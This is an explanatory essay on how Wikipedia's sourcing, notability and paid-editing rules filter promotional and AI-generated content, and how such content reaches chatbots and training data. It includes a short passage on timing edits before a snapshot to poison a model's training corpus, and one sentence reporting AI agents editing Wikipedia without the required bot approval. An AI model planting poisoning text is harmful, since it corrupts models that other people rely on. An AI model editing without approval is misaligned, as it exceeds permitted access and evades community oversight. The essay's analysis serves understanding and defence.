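# How open knowledge commons resist promotional and synthetic content, and what that means for training data

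## Open knowledge sites and the ways their content is corrupted

An open knowledge commons is a freely reusable body of knowledge written and checked mostly by volunteers. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia, is the best known. Others include Wikidata, an editable database of facts and a sister project of Wikipedia, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The name comes from the shared land of medieval villages, but copying an article, unlike grazing a pasture, leaves just as much for everyone else. So although heavy automated copying does strain a site's servers, overuse is less of a danger than what people add to the site.

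Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started Wikipedia in January 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, an encyclopedia whose expert-written articles had to pass a formal review before publication. On Wikipedia, an edit normally goes live when its author saves it, and others check it afterwards, if at all. This method has produced more than 7 million articles in English and editions in over 300 languages, but it also means that readers can usually see a false or flattering sentence before anyone has checked it. Some editions make exceptions. The German edition keeps reviewed versions of articles, and the English edition holds back newcomers' edits to some contentious pages until an established user has looked at them.

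### How an article comes about

Wikipedia contributors choose which articles to write. On the English edition, creating an article requires an account that is at least four days old and has made ten edits, but changing most existing articles requires no account. Contributors do not have to identify themselves, so an account may publicly show only a username and a record of edits. Programs may also edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves. Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI's agents failed to meet this requirement in 2026.

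Every save creates a new revision, and the software keeps the old ones. Anyone can open the list of revisions, called the revision history, from a tab at the top of the article. According to Wikipedia's *Help:Page history* (2004), each entry gives the date and time of the edit, the username or IP address behind it, and a short summary if the editor wrote one. A reader can compare any two revisions to see which words changed. Anyone can usually undo a change with a click, and an edit that undoes an earlier one is called a revert. Nearly everyone who investigates bad content relies mainly on the revision history. It records what an account did and when, but not who was using the account, who paid for the edit, or whether the sentence is true.

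Editors who disagree are supposed to stop reverting each other and seek consensus on the talk page, a discussion page attached to each article. If a formal discussion ends without an obvious result, an uninvolved editor may close it, weighing the strength of the arguments first and the number of people behind them second. The English edition has about 800 administrators, whom other editors appoint after a public vetting. They can delete pages, lock them against changes and block accounts, but they have no more say than other editors in what an article should contain. The Arbitration Committee, the last resort for disputes on the English edition, judges how people behaved and declines to rule on which version of an article is right.

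The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that owns the site, runs the servers and software but describes itself in its terms of use as a hosting provider with no editorial role. It generally does not write, monitor or delete content, with rare exceptions such as legal compliance or an urgent threat of serious harm. The volunteers of each language edition make and enforce their own content policies, though the Foundation sets some conditions for all users, including a duty to disclose paid editing. There is no editor-in-chief whom a company could lobby for a kinder article, and nobody whose job is to remove a planted claim when a reader finds one.

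### One edit and the defences in its way

Suppose the founder of a small firm that makes water filters finds its Wikipedia article dull. She adds that the firm "is widely regarded as the region's leading maker of household filters" and cites a trade magazine. The magazine and the report she cites are both real, but the report covers the opening of her second factory, and in it she herself calls the firm a leader.

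The sourcing rules apply to that sentence from the moment she saves it. Under the rule of verifiability, a reader must be able to check a claim against a published reliable source. Her citation appears to meet this rule, but the only support in the magazine is one person's opinion of her own business, which cannot justify the words "widely regarded". Editors call this failed verification, meaning that the source exists but does not support the claim. Someone has to check the magazine to notice it. If the firm had not already been covered in the encyclopedia, she would also have faced the test of notability, which requires a subject to have enough independent coverage to deserve an article. That test keeps out articles about obscure firms but does little to stop someone adding a sentence to an existing article.

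She also has a conflict of interest, a tie to the firm that could bias her editing. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline discourages people from writing about themselves, their employers or their clients. Under the guideline, a conflict is a fact about her situation rather than a judgement of her integrity, so she has one even though she sincerely believes the sentence. If she is editing as part of her paid work, the terms of use also require her to disclose the conflict. Both rules work only if she knows about them and chooses to comply. An honest founder would declare her position and propose the sentence on the talk page for someone else to judge, but in this story she does neither.

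The next step is patrolling, in which volunteers and software check recent edits and new pages. Her edit appears in a public stream of changes, where programs look for signs of damage and people look at whatever seems suspicious. The edit contains no obscenity, deletes nothing and includes a footnote. A filter strict enough to stop it would also stop many honest newcomers who write clumsily about companies. The share of good items that a detector wrongly flags is its false-positive rate, and a high rate harms a site that depends on new volunteers.

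Whether corrupted content is caught depends largely on how many people care about the page. Registered Wikipedia editors can keep a watchlist, which alerts them to changes in articles they have chosen, and popular articles have many watchers. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) discusses Amy Bruckman's argument that false information becomes harder to insert as a page draws more visitors, because more people monitor each edit. The essay is a defence of Wikipedia and relies more on reasoning than measurement here, but the mechanism is plausible. It would leave an article on a regional maker of water filters poorly protected, since the company's founder may be the only person watching it.

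Suppose a patroller does revert her edit. Two days later another account restores the sentence, saying that it has a source. If the founder also controls that account and is using it to pass as a second person, it is a sockpuppet. A different group of volunteers may investigate whether one person runs both accounts by comparing when they edit, which articles they edit and how they write. The volunteers might block both accounts, but they might also never hear of the case, since someone has to suspect a link first.

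Editors may remove the promotional sentence within a minute, or it may stay for years. The time an insertion remains visible is its survival time. Without it, a count of planted edits is a poor measure of harm, because harm depends on how many people read the sentence before its removal and on who copied it. Some people copy the whole site's text at one moment, which is called a snapshot. A snapshot taken while the sentence praising the founder was visible will still contain it long after editors have removed it from Wikipedia.

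### Four kinds of bad content

The founder's edit is a promotional insertion, meaning an edit or article meant to improve the standing of a person, firm, state or cause. Promotion can be open or hidden, and can come from one account or many. Text from a language model is a different problem, and is often not meant to promote anything. This section separates four kinds of bad content because a defence that stops one can be useless against another.

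Open self-promotion is the easiest kind to spot. A musician writes about his own career under his own name, or an account named after a company adds a list of the company's awards. The username identifies the author, the text tends to read like a brochure, and the author often doesn't know that a rule exists. Editors can explain the rule and remove the text. The work is still a burden because new cases keep arriving and because some of the material is accurate and useful, such as a founder's account of when her factory opened.

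In covert paid editing, a client who wants publicity hires an experienced editor who knows what patrollers look for. The editor therefore writes in a flat tone, cites newspapers, and first builds up a record of harmless edits to unrelated articles. It is undisclosed paid editing if the editor also omits the disclosure that the terms of use require. The text alone may give no sign of it. Evidence, where there is any, tends to lie elsewhere, such as in an advertisement for editing services or in one account's edits to articles about a dozen unconnected firms. The Signpost (2014), Wikipedia's community newspaper, described how the public relations company Wiki-PR had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles for paying clients through many concealed accounts. To act against the company, the Wikimedia Foundation had to rely on a clause about false statements, impersonation and fraud.

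In a coordinated campaign, several accounts act together while appearing independent. Governments, political movements and groups of enthusiasts can all organise one, with or without money being involved. These campaigns partly target how Wikipedia settles disagreements. For example, one account adds a paragraph, a second defends it on the talk page, and three more argue in a deletion debate that the subject is obviously notable, so an outsider sees five people agreeing. Patrollers judge edits one at a time, which is a poor way to find the group because each account does so little. But the members leave traces in the public history, and the larger the group and the longer it works together, the more traces there are to compare.

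Some people post synthetic text in good faith. Synthetic text is any text produced by a language model or a machine translation program, whatever the poster's intent. For example, a retired teacher might notice that a local river has no article, ask a chatbot for one and paste in the result. She has no client, second account or conflict of interest, so rules on disclosing payment do not apply to her and searches for sockpuppets will not find her. The article will probably be fluent, even-toned and full of references, which are features patrollers have long used to recognise careful work.

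Its faults are harder to see. A reference may lead to a real book that doesn't support the claim, or to no book at all. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer with WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who look for such text, discusses unreliable citations among the problems of AI-written articles in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Wales told the news agency AFP that newer models fabricate less, but he still called the problem "very, very bad" and would not trust AI with a direct role in editing, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. Fewer errors are better for readers but can make checking harder, because one invented fact in an otherwise sound article is harder to find than ten. The teacher spends a minute on her article, while a volunteer who wants to be sure of it has to look up every reference.

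These kinds of corruption overlap. Wiki-PR sold covert editing and used a coordinated set of accounts to deliver it. The founder could have asked a chatbot to write her sentence in a neutral style, and a firm like Wiki-PR could now do the same for every client, varying the style from account to account. Editors also can only infer intent. Identical paragraphs from a publicist and an admirer do the same harm to the article, and differ only in which rule the author broke and where an investigator might find evidence of it.

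### Beyond the site

Text that survives on Wikipedia is copied elsewhere. Contributors release it under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which the Wikimedia Foundation's terms forbid them to revoke. Anyone may reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and pass on the same freedom. Search engines pick up new articles quickly; El Louadi, relying on an article from 2023, puts the delay at about 15 minutes once an article has passed Wikipedia's checks. Chatbots answer questions from Wikipedia's text, and AI developers gather it in bulk for training. Readers who meet a promotional claim in one of these places don't see the revision history or the talk page, where somebody may already be disputing it. They are also less likely to correct it, because they aren't on the page with the edit button. How far readers have moved away from Wikipedia is uncertain. King's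 College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) reports a comparison of page views in 12 languages, six of them with access to ChatGPT, which found no fall after the chatbot's arrival in 2022, only slower growth where people could use it.

A language model can take in Wikipedia's text by two routes, which differ in what happens after a correction. One is retrieval. When a user asks which firms make good water filters, the chatbot's software searches the web, fetches the current article, and gives its text to the model, which writes an answer from it. The founder's sentence affects the answer until an editor reverts it and the software fetches a fresh copy. The chatbot may link to the page, so that a doubtful user can check it, or it may give no credit. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist who worked on the King's College London study, complains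 that AI search summaries draw on Wikipedia without naming it.

Training happens earlier and leaves less to inspect. A developer assembles a training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers passage by passage so that it predicts that text better. The trained model contains no page that anyone could open and correct. If the corpus includes a snapshot taken while the founder's sentence was live, a later revert on Wikipedia doesn't change that model. To correct it, the developer has to train again on a newer copy or adjust the model by other means. One boast about water filters among billions of sentences will probably leave no detectable trace. But someone who understood the timing could try to change what a model does or says by adding text to a site shortly before a snapshot. This is called data poisoning, and the inserted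 text needs to survive only until the copy is taken.

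## How Wikipedia's sourcing rules filter promotion

How long a planted promotional sentence lasts depends first on Wikipedia's content rules. Editors can apply these rules to a text and its sources without knowing who wrote the text or why, so the rules also cover text from promoters who don't identify themselves as required.

### What the rules demand, and of whom

Wikipedia's verifiability policy places the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores a statement. Editors must provide a citation in the text for quotations, contentious material about living people, and anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The cited source must explicitly contain the information. Personal knowledge does not count, so an engineer who designed a pump may not add its weight from memory.

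Once an editor has supplied a source that they believe in good faith to be sufficient, anyone who wants to remove the material has to name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or one that does not support the claim. This protects honest contributors from arbitrary deletions, but it also helps promoters, because a sceptical editor has to get hold of the source and read it before objecting. The policy offsets this a little. Verifiable material is not guaranteed inclusion, so the people who want a disputed passage in an article must win consensus for it, and an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources.

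A source's reliability depends on the work itself, its author, its publisher and the claim it is cited for. Wikipedia's policy favours publications with a reputation for checking facts, and usually ranks peer-reviewed work first in history, medicine and science. It largely rules out self-published material, including personal websites, social media posts, press releases and content farms. Editors may still cite a company's website for plain facts about the company, such as its founding year, provided the facts are not unduly self-serving and the article does not rely mainly on such sources.

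Under Wikipedia's neutrality rule, articles should represent the views found in reliable sources in rough proportion to their prominence, though the sources themselves need not be neutral. If an editor cites three favourable reviews of a water filter but leaves out a widely reported recall, the article breaks the rule even though every sentence is verifiable. Such an omission is harder to catch than a missing footnote because an editor has to know the coverage as a whole to notice it.

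The ban on original research prohibits editors from adding conclusions that don't appear in any source. One report might record that a firm gave filters to a town in 2019, and another that stomach illness there fell in 2020. An editor may not combine the two to suggest that the filters made people healthier.

To qualify for a Wikipedia article, a subject must be notable, which requires significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. Wikipedia's page *What is significant coverage?* contrasts a book-length history of IBM with a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton played in a jazz band at school, which gives almost no information about the band. Wikipedia's general guideline does not count advertising, press releases or the subject's own website as independent, and it usually counts several items from one author or organisation as one source. Suitable sources must exist, but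 the article need not cite them yet.

Companies face a stricter version of this test than most subjects. The Signpost (2018) reported a push to raise content standards further, including debate over the guideline for organisations. People have more ways to qualify. The guideline for academics uses different principles from the general one, so a scientist can earn an article through the influence of her research even if no newspaper has profiled her. *Wikipedia Notability Requirements*, a guide for clients by the marketing agency Discoverability, likewise says that achievement in a field and lasting contributions help a person qualify, while a company needs independent coverage by journalists.

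### Rated sources and blocked links

Wikipedia editors kept arguing about the same newspapers, so they began summarizing the outcomes in a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. It covers only publications that have been discussed repeatedly. The ratings run from "generally reliable" through "marginally reliable" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", meaning editors should generally not cite the source. According to Wikipedia's account of the system, editors should not treat a good rating as advance approval or a bad one as an order to remove every citation on sight.

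The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, became the first deprecated source in 2017, after a community discussion found a record of "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources. Wikipedia editors may also deprecate a source that reviews content before publication if they see no fact-checking in that review. Wikipedia's perennial sources list records that editors deprecated Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, in 2020 because they found its standards very low, even though its administrators look at edits before they appear.

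Deprecation still depends largely on people noticing the citations. According to an earlier version of Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, an editor can technically save a citation to a deprecated source, but the software blocks any edit that contains a link on the spam blacklist and shows an error message. One blacklist covers the English edition and another covers all Wikimedia projects. They exist to stop persistent abuse, usually people inserting links repeatedly, and Wikipedia's *Perennial sources list* names the travel site The Points Guy and the business database ZoomInfo among the blocked addresses. Because the ratings and the blacklists record past problems, a website that opened last month is on neither, and an editor who finds it has to judge it without their help.

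### A start-up with ten press items

The marketing manager of a hypothetical two-year-old company that sells soil sensors to farmers drafts a Wikipedia article about the company. The draft has ten references, which are all genuine and mention the company by name. A reviewer who opens each one might sort them like this.

| Items | What they are | Why they do not establish notability |
|---|---|---|
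| 4 | A press release about a funding round, on a wire service and on three sites that copied it | The company wrote the text, and four copies are one text |
| 2 | A question-and-answer interview in a trade magazine, and a podcast | The claims are the founder's own |
| 2 | A "partner content" feature, and a guest column under the founder's name | The company paid for one and wrote the other |
| 1 | One sentence in a newspaper's survey of twenty farming start-ups | Independent, but a passing mention |
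| 1 | A local reporter's three-paragraph notice of the new office | Independent, but brief and routine |

The start-up has no qualifying sources. Paid consultants give clients much the same reading of the rules. Beutler Ink's *Independent Sources* puts content that a company has paid for in the same class as its press releases. A long article by a reporter who spent a week with farmers and described how the sensors performed would help the start-up. It would help even if she found that the sensors gave false readings after rain, because notability depends on attention, whether favorable or not. One such article would probably still not be enough, since the guideline calls for several.

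Wikipedia's advice for spotting "churnalism", the practice of running press releases as news, is to look for a staff writer's byline and search for the headline. If the same text turns up on several press-release services, the company probably wrote it. Interviews require more judgement because a reporter may add her own research between the quotations.

Wikipedia reviewers declined the software company InstallAware's draft eight times, according to *InstallAware Unaware*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. The draft's references included Wikipedia, and when the blogger searched Google News and the Lexis-Nexis archive for better ones, only press releases came up. The rules clearly worked here, but this was about the easiest kind of case to filter, because the company submitted its draft for review and its sources were obviously weak.

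*Wikipedia and science*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, credits the citation requirement, in force since 2006, with helping the encyclopedia mature, though some older French articles remain weak. This assessment is an informed opinion and doesn't measure how much promotion the rules keep out.

When the draft fails, the marketing manager can still cite the trade magazine for a sentence about the company in the existing article on soil sensors, because notability does not apply to single sentences.

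### Coverage that a company can buy

Editors check whether a source exists, looks sound and supports the sentence, so anyone who can produce such a source can get promotional text past them. The cheapest way is to buy an article in a publication that editors trust.

If the publisher labels the article as advertising, an attentive editor will discount it. If the label is missing, or disappears when another site republishes the piece, the editor relies on signs of honest reporting, chiefly a named staff writer and text that appears nowhere else, but a paid article can have both. The byline may even be fake. According to Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French online news outlet Next, half the journalists on some websites of one of France's three main internet media groups did not exist (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). Manach also says two of the country's biggest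 news publishers now sell branded services designed to get clients mentioned by chatbots.

Wikipedia's editors rate sources mainly by publication, which works less well when a newspaper sells space on the same website that earned a good rating for its reporters' work, as some may do. Editors can record exceptions for sponsored sections, but only if they know the sections exist and can recognise the articles in them.

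### Errors that come back as sources

A mistake on Wikipedia can also end up cited to a source that copied it from Wikipedia. The verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia, sites that copy it, and publications that rely on it, but the ban is hard to apply to a newspaper that took a fact from a Wikipedia article without saying so.

Suppose an editor adds a wrong founding date to the article on a brewery, and a reporter copies it into a feature. Months later, another editor notices that the date has no source, finds the feature and cites it in good faith. The error is then harder to remove, because anyone who objects has to explain why a reputable newspaper is wrong. In a real case, an American student wrote in the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He added the name as a joke in 2008. British newspapers picked it up, and the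 article later cited one of them as evidence for it.

Copying without checking is older than Wikipedia. El Louadi recounts how medical writers cited a "Dr. O. Uplavici" for about 50 years, although the name was the Czech title of an 1887 paper on dysentery, which a German journal had listed without its author. A researcher identified the mistake in 1938. Checking is easier on Wikipedia, at least in principle, although few people do it for a date that already has a respectable footnote. The revision history shows the day a claim entered an article, so an editor can look for a source that printed it earlier and treat the claim as suspect if there is none.

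The loop is useful to a promoter, but it is slow, and it is unreliable because it depends on fooling a journalist. Generating an entire news site avoids both problems.

### News sites written by AI

On 12 November 2026, Next and Wikimédia France, which supports Wikipedia in France, announced a partnership against AI-generated news sites. Wikipedia had identified more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 French-language sites that Next regarded as largely AI-generated, according to a summary of Next's article in *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), published in the CNRS bulletin LaLIST. Next's database held about 20,000 such sites, so Wikipedia was citing more than one in ten of them.

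That comes to about 14 references per site. If all of the references are in the French edition, they affect at most about 1 percent of its roughly 2.8 million articles. Dealing with them is still a lot of work for volunteers.

Manach began compiling the list in early 2024, when automatic news alerts sent him to sites he had never heard of. He told Jordaan that he never uses automatic AI detectors, because they wrongly flag too many human texts and miss too many artificial ones. He looks for several signs together, more in the data around an article than in its prose. He checks whether the author exists, how many articles they publish and at what hours, who the legal notice names as publisher, and how many other sites that publisher runs. He also checks domain registrations and advertising account numbers for links to sites already on the list, and considers whether the layout and tone resemble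 a chatbot's. Pictures without a credit to a photographer or agency are another warning sign, according to Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*.

The ownership checks help explain how a small team could list so many sites, because a shared advertising number can lead from one site to dozens. Manach estimates that fewer than 300 operators launched more than three-quarters of the sites, and that about 100 of those operators each run more than 20. Most of the sites exist to earn money from advertisements or from links that raise other sites in search results. Some, such as those in the pro-Russian Pravda network, spread disinformation, but Manach considers them a minority.

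Some evidence suggests that the classification is sound. In 2025, Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers a first list of just over 800 AI-generated sites that the encyclopedia then cited, and the volunteers found no false positives, according to the partners' joint article, *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026). This is a good result for a method that relies on human judgement, but it comes from the people who run the project and covers far fewer sites than the 2,187 now in question. It also doesn't show how many AI-written sites Next has missed.

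The list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026, but part of that growth may be due to Next searching harder and receiving more than 5,000 reports through a browser extension that warns readers about listed sites. The wording also changed. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) counted 8,900 sites generated "wholly or partly" by AI, whereas the 2026 announcements refer to sites that are mostly AI-generated. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found only 3,749 AI content farms across 16 languages by July 2026, when Next had about 15,000 in French alone. Differences in definition and effort probably explain much of that gap.

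Wikipedia's editors may well have cited many of these sites innocently. GESTE, an association of French online publishers, reports in *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) that 23 million people in France, nearly 40 percent of the population, visited at least one of 232 tracked sites in April 2026, and that more than 60 percent of the traffic came from Google. An editor looking for a source uses the same search engine and sees a page laid out like a newspaper. The policy already excludes content farms, so the rule was adequate, but editors had difficulty recognising which sites it covered.

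A sentence that cites one of these sites may still be true. At least a quarter of the first 75 or so sites that Manach and his students examined consisted of plagiarised news, and an editor can often find the original article and cite that instead. Some sites employed journalists before the owners replaced them with AI, so an older reference may be sound. Others published invented stories, such as a report that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025. Deleting all 30,000 references by program would be quick, but it would leave true statements unsourced and false ones in place, without the footnotes that might have helped editors spot them.

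The partners therefore asked volunteers to work through 31 sites in December 2026, one a day. Those 31 are 1.4 percent of the cited sites. With an average number of references per site, they would account for only about 430 references, though the effort would cover more if the organisers chose the most heavily cited sites. No results had appeared by 5 December.

Next and Wikimédia France also want to block such sources before they enter articles, since Truong reports that new ones arrive every day. A blacklist could block known addresses, but a public one would show operators when to move. Waugh reported in 2025 that operators often switch to a new address when someone exposes them, which is why Manach kept his full list secret. Blocking also comes too late once reporters have repeated a site's false story. Human journalists repeated one such story, that cars over ten years old would soon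 need an annual inspection, and an editor could then have cited their articles without linking to an AI-generated page.

### How often ordinary citations hold up

People cited sources badly on Wikipedia long before chatbots existed, so a citation failure rate for AI-written text means little without the same rate for human-written articles. The best way to measure that would be to pick citations at random from human-written articles and check whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. The available figures measure related things, but not this rate.

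SIDE, an AI system tested in a 2023 study, flags citations that seem unlikely to support their claims and searches the web for better ones. Its developers trained it on references from Wikipedia's best articles. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* reports that, among the 10 percent of citations SIDE rated least verifiable, human editors preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70 percent of the time. This indicates that poor citations were common enough in 2023 for a program to find many of them, but it doesn't establish what share of all citations fail. An editor may prefer a new source because it is clearer, even if the old one was adequate, and the result doesn't show how many of the other 90 percent were faulty.

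El Louadi reports that more than 604,000 pages carried at least one "citation needed" tag in June 2025, and treats the number as a sign of openness. That is fair, since few newspapers mark their own unsupported sentences. But the tag marks missing citations, so a claim with a bad citation may carry no warning. He also cites a 2005 comparison in *Nature*, which found about four errors per science article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopædia Britannica. That comparison measured accuracy, but a true statement can still cite a source that doesn't support it.

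None of these figures can be fairly compared with the finding in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that more than two-thirds of articles flagged as AI-written failed verification. That figure counts articles, and an article with 40 citations has 40 chances to fail. A fair comparison would apply the same check to human-written articles of similar length.

### Whether the rules favour subjects with money

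Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade publication, warns that press releases, guest columns and question-and-answer interviews will not impress Wikipedia's editors. It recommends long articles by staff writers at outlets such as The Wall Street Journal or Wired. The advice is accurate, and a company with a publicity budget can follow it. An agency can spend a year pitching the founder's story to reporters until one writes it. The resulting article is genuine, and editors would be right to count it. A comparable firm with no agency, in a town whose newspaper has closed, gets no such article and no Wikipedia page.

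Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, made a political version of this complaint in a 2021 interview. As El Louadi summarises it, Sanger thinks Wikipedia has come to reflect the establishment's view because of its reliance on official sources and the hidden influence of paid editors. Press coverage does follow wealth and power to some extent, and an encyclopedia that summarises published sources will do the same.

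The defence of the sourcing rules is that looser ones would favour money more. If a press release were enough, any company could get an article by paying a wire service, and volunteers would have no agreed reason to refuse. The independence test makes buying attention expensive and uncertain, since a reporter can decline the story or uncover something the founder wants kept quiet. For companies, that seems the stronger argument. It is weaker for a village school or a poet who writes in a language with few newspapers, because the test excludes them even though neither was trying to buy attention.

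## Conflict-of-interest and paid-editing rules

Besides its sourcing rules, which apply no matter who wrote a text, Wikipedia has rules that ask people with a stake in a subject to disclose it and let someone else decide what goes into the article. Volunteers on the English edition maintain a conflict-of-interest guideline. The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use, which take precedence over that guideline, have required disclosure of paid editing since June 2014.

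### The guideline and the terms of use

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline covers family, friendship, politics and religion as well as money, and someone writing about a competitor can have a conflict too. The guideline strongly discourages people with a conflict from editing directly but does not forbid it. An editor with an unpaid conflict may correct spelling, repair a dead link or undo obvious vandalism, and the subject of a biography may remove a defamatory statement at once.

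The duty to disclose payment is stricter. The Foundation introduced it after the Wiki-PR affair, having already called undisclosed paid advocacy a "black hat practice" in October 2013, according to infoDOCKET's *Changes at Wikimedia* (2014). The trade site MarTech reported that the proposal drew 320,000 words of discussion and 6.3 million views. The Foundation updated its terms again in 2023 after a consultation from February to April, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023), and the duty remains.

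Paid editors must name their employer (whoever pays them), their client (whoever benefits) and any other relevant affiliation. A freelancer hired by an agency to write about a maker of soil sensors, for example, must name both the agency and the manufacturer. Goods and services count as payment, as does money the editor only expects to receive. The disclosure can go on the editor's user page, on the article's talk page or in the summary attached to each edit. Paid editors must also link to any outside account where they advertise paid editing, which lets volunteers compare the advertisements with the declared edits.

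The rules are harder to apply to salaried staff, because disclosure depends on what the salary is for. Under the Wikimedia Foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure*, a professor must disclose if her university pays her to write about it on Wikipedia, but not if it only encourages its staff to contribute, because her salary is then for teaching and research. A marketing department could exploit that distinction by keeping its instructions vague, though the guideline would still treat its employees as having a financial conflict.

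When the clause appeared, The Signpost predicted that it was so broad that the Foundation would have to enforce it selectively to avoid catching well-meaning editors. Individual projects may replace the clause with their own policy. Wikimedia Commons, the shared library of images and other media, has done so, and its *Paid contribution disclosure policy* does not require paid contributors to disclose.

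Editors who break these rules usually first get a warning on their talk page. If they continue, another volunteer can report them to a public noticeboard for conflicts of interest, and an administrator can block their accounts. Editors may also add a notice to the article telling readers of the suspected conflict. Sanctions vary even for administrators, who must know the rules. In 2025 the Arbitration Committee removed Tinucherian's administrator powers and admonished him for breaking both the paid-editing and the conflict-of-interest rules, but did not ban him (Smallbones and Soni, 2025, *Sysop Tinucherian removed and admonished by the ArbCom*).

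### The permitted route

Suppose the marketing manager of the soil-sensor company decides to follow the rules. She opens a personal account, since the guideline does not allow accounts that belong to an organisation, and names her employer on her user page. Her next step depends on whether the company already has an article.

If a subject has no Wikipedia article, an editor with a conflict of interest submits a draft to Articles for Creation, where experienced editors review new articles before publication. A reviewer can accept the draft, decline it with reasons and allow the editor to resubmit, or reject it, which rules out another submission. Administrators delete drafts that nobody has edited for six months.

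If the article exists, she posts an edit request on its talk page. She describes the change, gives her reasons and sources, and points out anything contentious, such as the removal of criticism. A template adds the request to a queue. The volunteer who reviews it should search for independent sources rather than rely on hers, check whether anything important is missing, and look for detail that might bury something negative. Volunteers who add her text must name her in the edit summary and say that she has a conflict of interest. Volunteers may also decline to act on the request.

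Several figures show how drafts fare, but none separates paid authors from other newcomers. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), a Foundation employee, used Wikipedia's own logs for *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process* and did part of the analysis in spare time. Lumino, a digital agency that advises companies on Wikipedia, followed 1,009 drafts in late 2025 and published the results in *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC*.

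| What the figure counts | Share accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts published in 2024, out of all those published or deleted | 10.4% | Samwalton9-WMF |
| Review decisions in ordinary months | about 16% | Samwalton9-WMF |
| Review decisions during a drive to clear the backlog, November 2023 | about 31% | Samwalton9-WMF |
| Drafts that passed a first screening, late 2025 | 27% | Lumino |
| Business drafts in the same sample | 15% | Lumino |
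| Technology companies in the same sample | 6% | Lumino |

The lowest overall figure includes abandoned drafts, and the 16 percent figure includes each resubmission as a separate draft. Lumino's 27 percent is higher partly because its sample left out the worst drafts. Lumino also has a commercial interest in showing that the process is difficult, but the low rate it found for companies fits the stricter notability test companies face. Reviewers gave lack of notability as the main reason for more than half of refusals.

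The queue grows and shrinks with the volunteers' efforts. Wikipedia's *Pending AfC submissions* listed 2,494 drafts in early April 2025, and a volunteer drive to clear the backlog had brought the number below 500 by early June. If the 12,209 drafts published in 2024 were 16 percent of all decisions, reviewers made about 76,000 decisions that year, or 210 a day. At that rate, they would need about 12 days to work through the April queue. But they don't take drafts in order, and one on the April list, which a reviewer had already declined once, had been waiting since 12 March. Reviewers told Samwalton9-WMF that long or complex drafts tend to wait until a drive, which may be why acceptance rises during drives.

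Monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23 percent above the average for earlier years, though they seemed to be easing in the second half of the year. The number of distinct drafts was only about 13 percent higher, so part of the extra work came from authors resubmitting drafts. In Lumino's sample, 11 of the 219 reviewers handled about 40 percent of the drafts.

Figures for edit requests are scarcer. William Beutler, who runs the Wikipedia consultancy Beutler Ink, argued for a simpler system in *Why the Terms of Use change didn't curtail undisclosed paid editing* (2019). He wrote that a few volunteers had largely kept up with the queue, but that a client could not know when anyone would review a request or what criteria they would use.

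The second-quarter issue of Beutler Ink's *BINK Quarterly* (2026) reports that requests were at or near record levels by mid-2026, but it gives no numbers and recommends hiring "the right team". According to the first-quarter issue (2026), volunteers had already agreed to two improvements the firm proposed, a short summary of each request and a label showing whether anyone had started on it.

### Why honesty costs more

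The disclosure rule mainly constrains people who choose to follow it. A marketing manager who discloses her job must wait for a stricter review and will probably be refused, while a covert editor can publish the same article immediately. Suppose the article is worth $1,000 a month to the company and the covert editor charges $3,000. The company recovers the fee if the article lasts three months, and gains from every month after that. If administrators then block the account, the editor loses a username and the company is no worse off than before it hired the editor.

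Refusals also create customers for covert editors. Lumino says some vendors watch the review queue for companies whose drafts have failed, then offer to help. Honest consultants are at a disadvantage in competing for these clients because, under the guideline, paid editors should tell prospective clients that they cannot guarantee any outcome.

Some people break the rules without making this calculation. Beutler thinks many people with a conflict of interest barely know that the rules exist and would not know how to follow them. Clearer instructions could help those people but would do little about a firm that deliberately hides its work. Beutler, who supported the 2014 change, concedes that undisclosed paid editing remains a problem and that nobody has a reliable estimate of its extent.

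### What might deter a covert client

Deletion hurts the client more than a block does, because the company loses the article it paid for. But apart from the fee, the company is no worse off than before it commissioned the article.

Press exposure can do companies more damage. In 2011 journalists revealed that Bell Pottinger, then one of Britain's largest public relations firms, had manipulated Wikipedia articles for its clients, and the coverage publicly linked those clients to the practice. The threat of exposure works best against well-known companies, because a newspaper is unlikely to report that a little-known company paid for flattering text.

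Ten large public relations agencies also promised to follow Wikipedia's rules, in a June 2014 statement that Beutler helped to organise. An agency with a reputation to protect has some reason to keep its word, but the statement does not cover freelancers and firms that never signed it. Beutler himself says it has fallen short.

Consumer law could impose a heavier penalty. In 2012 a Munich court ruled that a company had advertised covertly by editing the German Wikipedia's article on frankincense preparations to influence customers. The court held that readers cannot be expected to look for disclosures on user and talk pages. On that reasoning, a company could comply with Wikipedia's disclosure rule and still break the law. The US Federal Trade Commission considers an advertisement deceptive if it imitates independent content such as a news report, and a covertly written encyclopedia article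 fits that description well.

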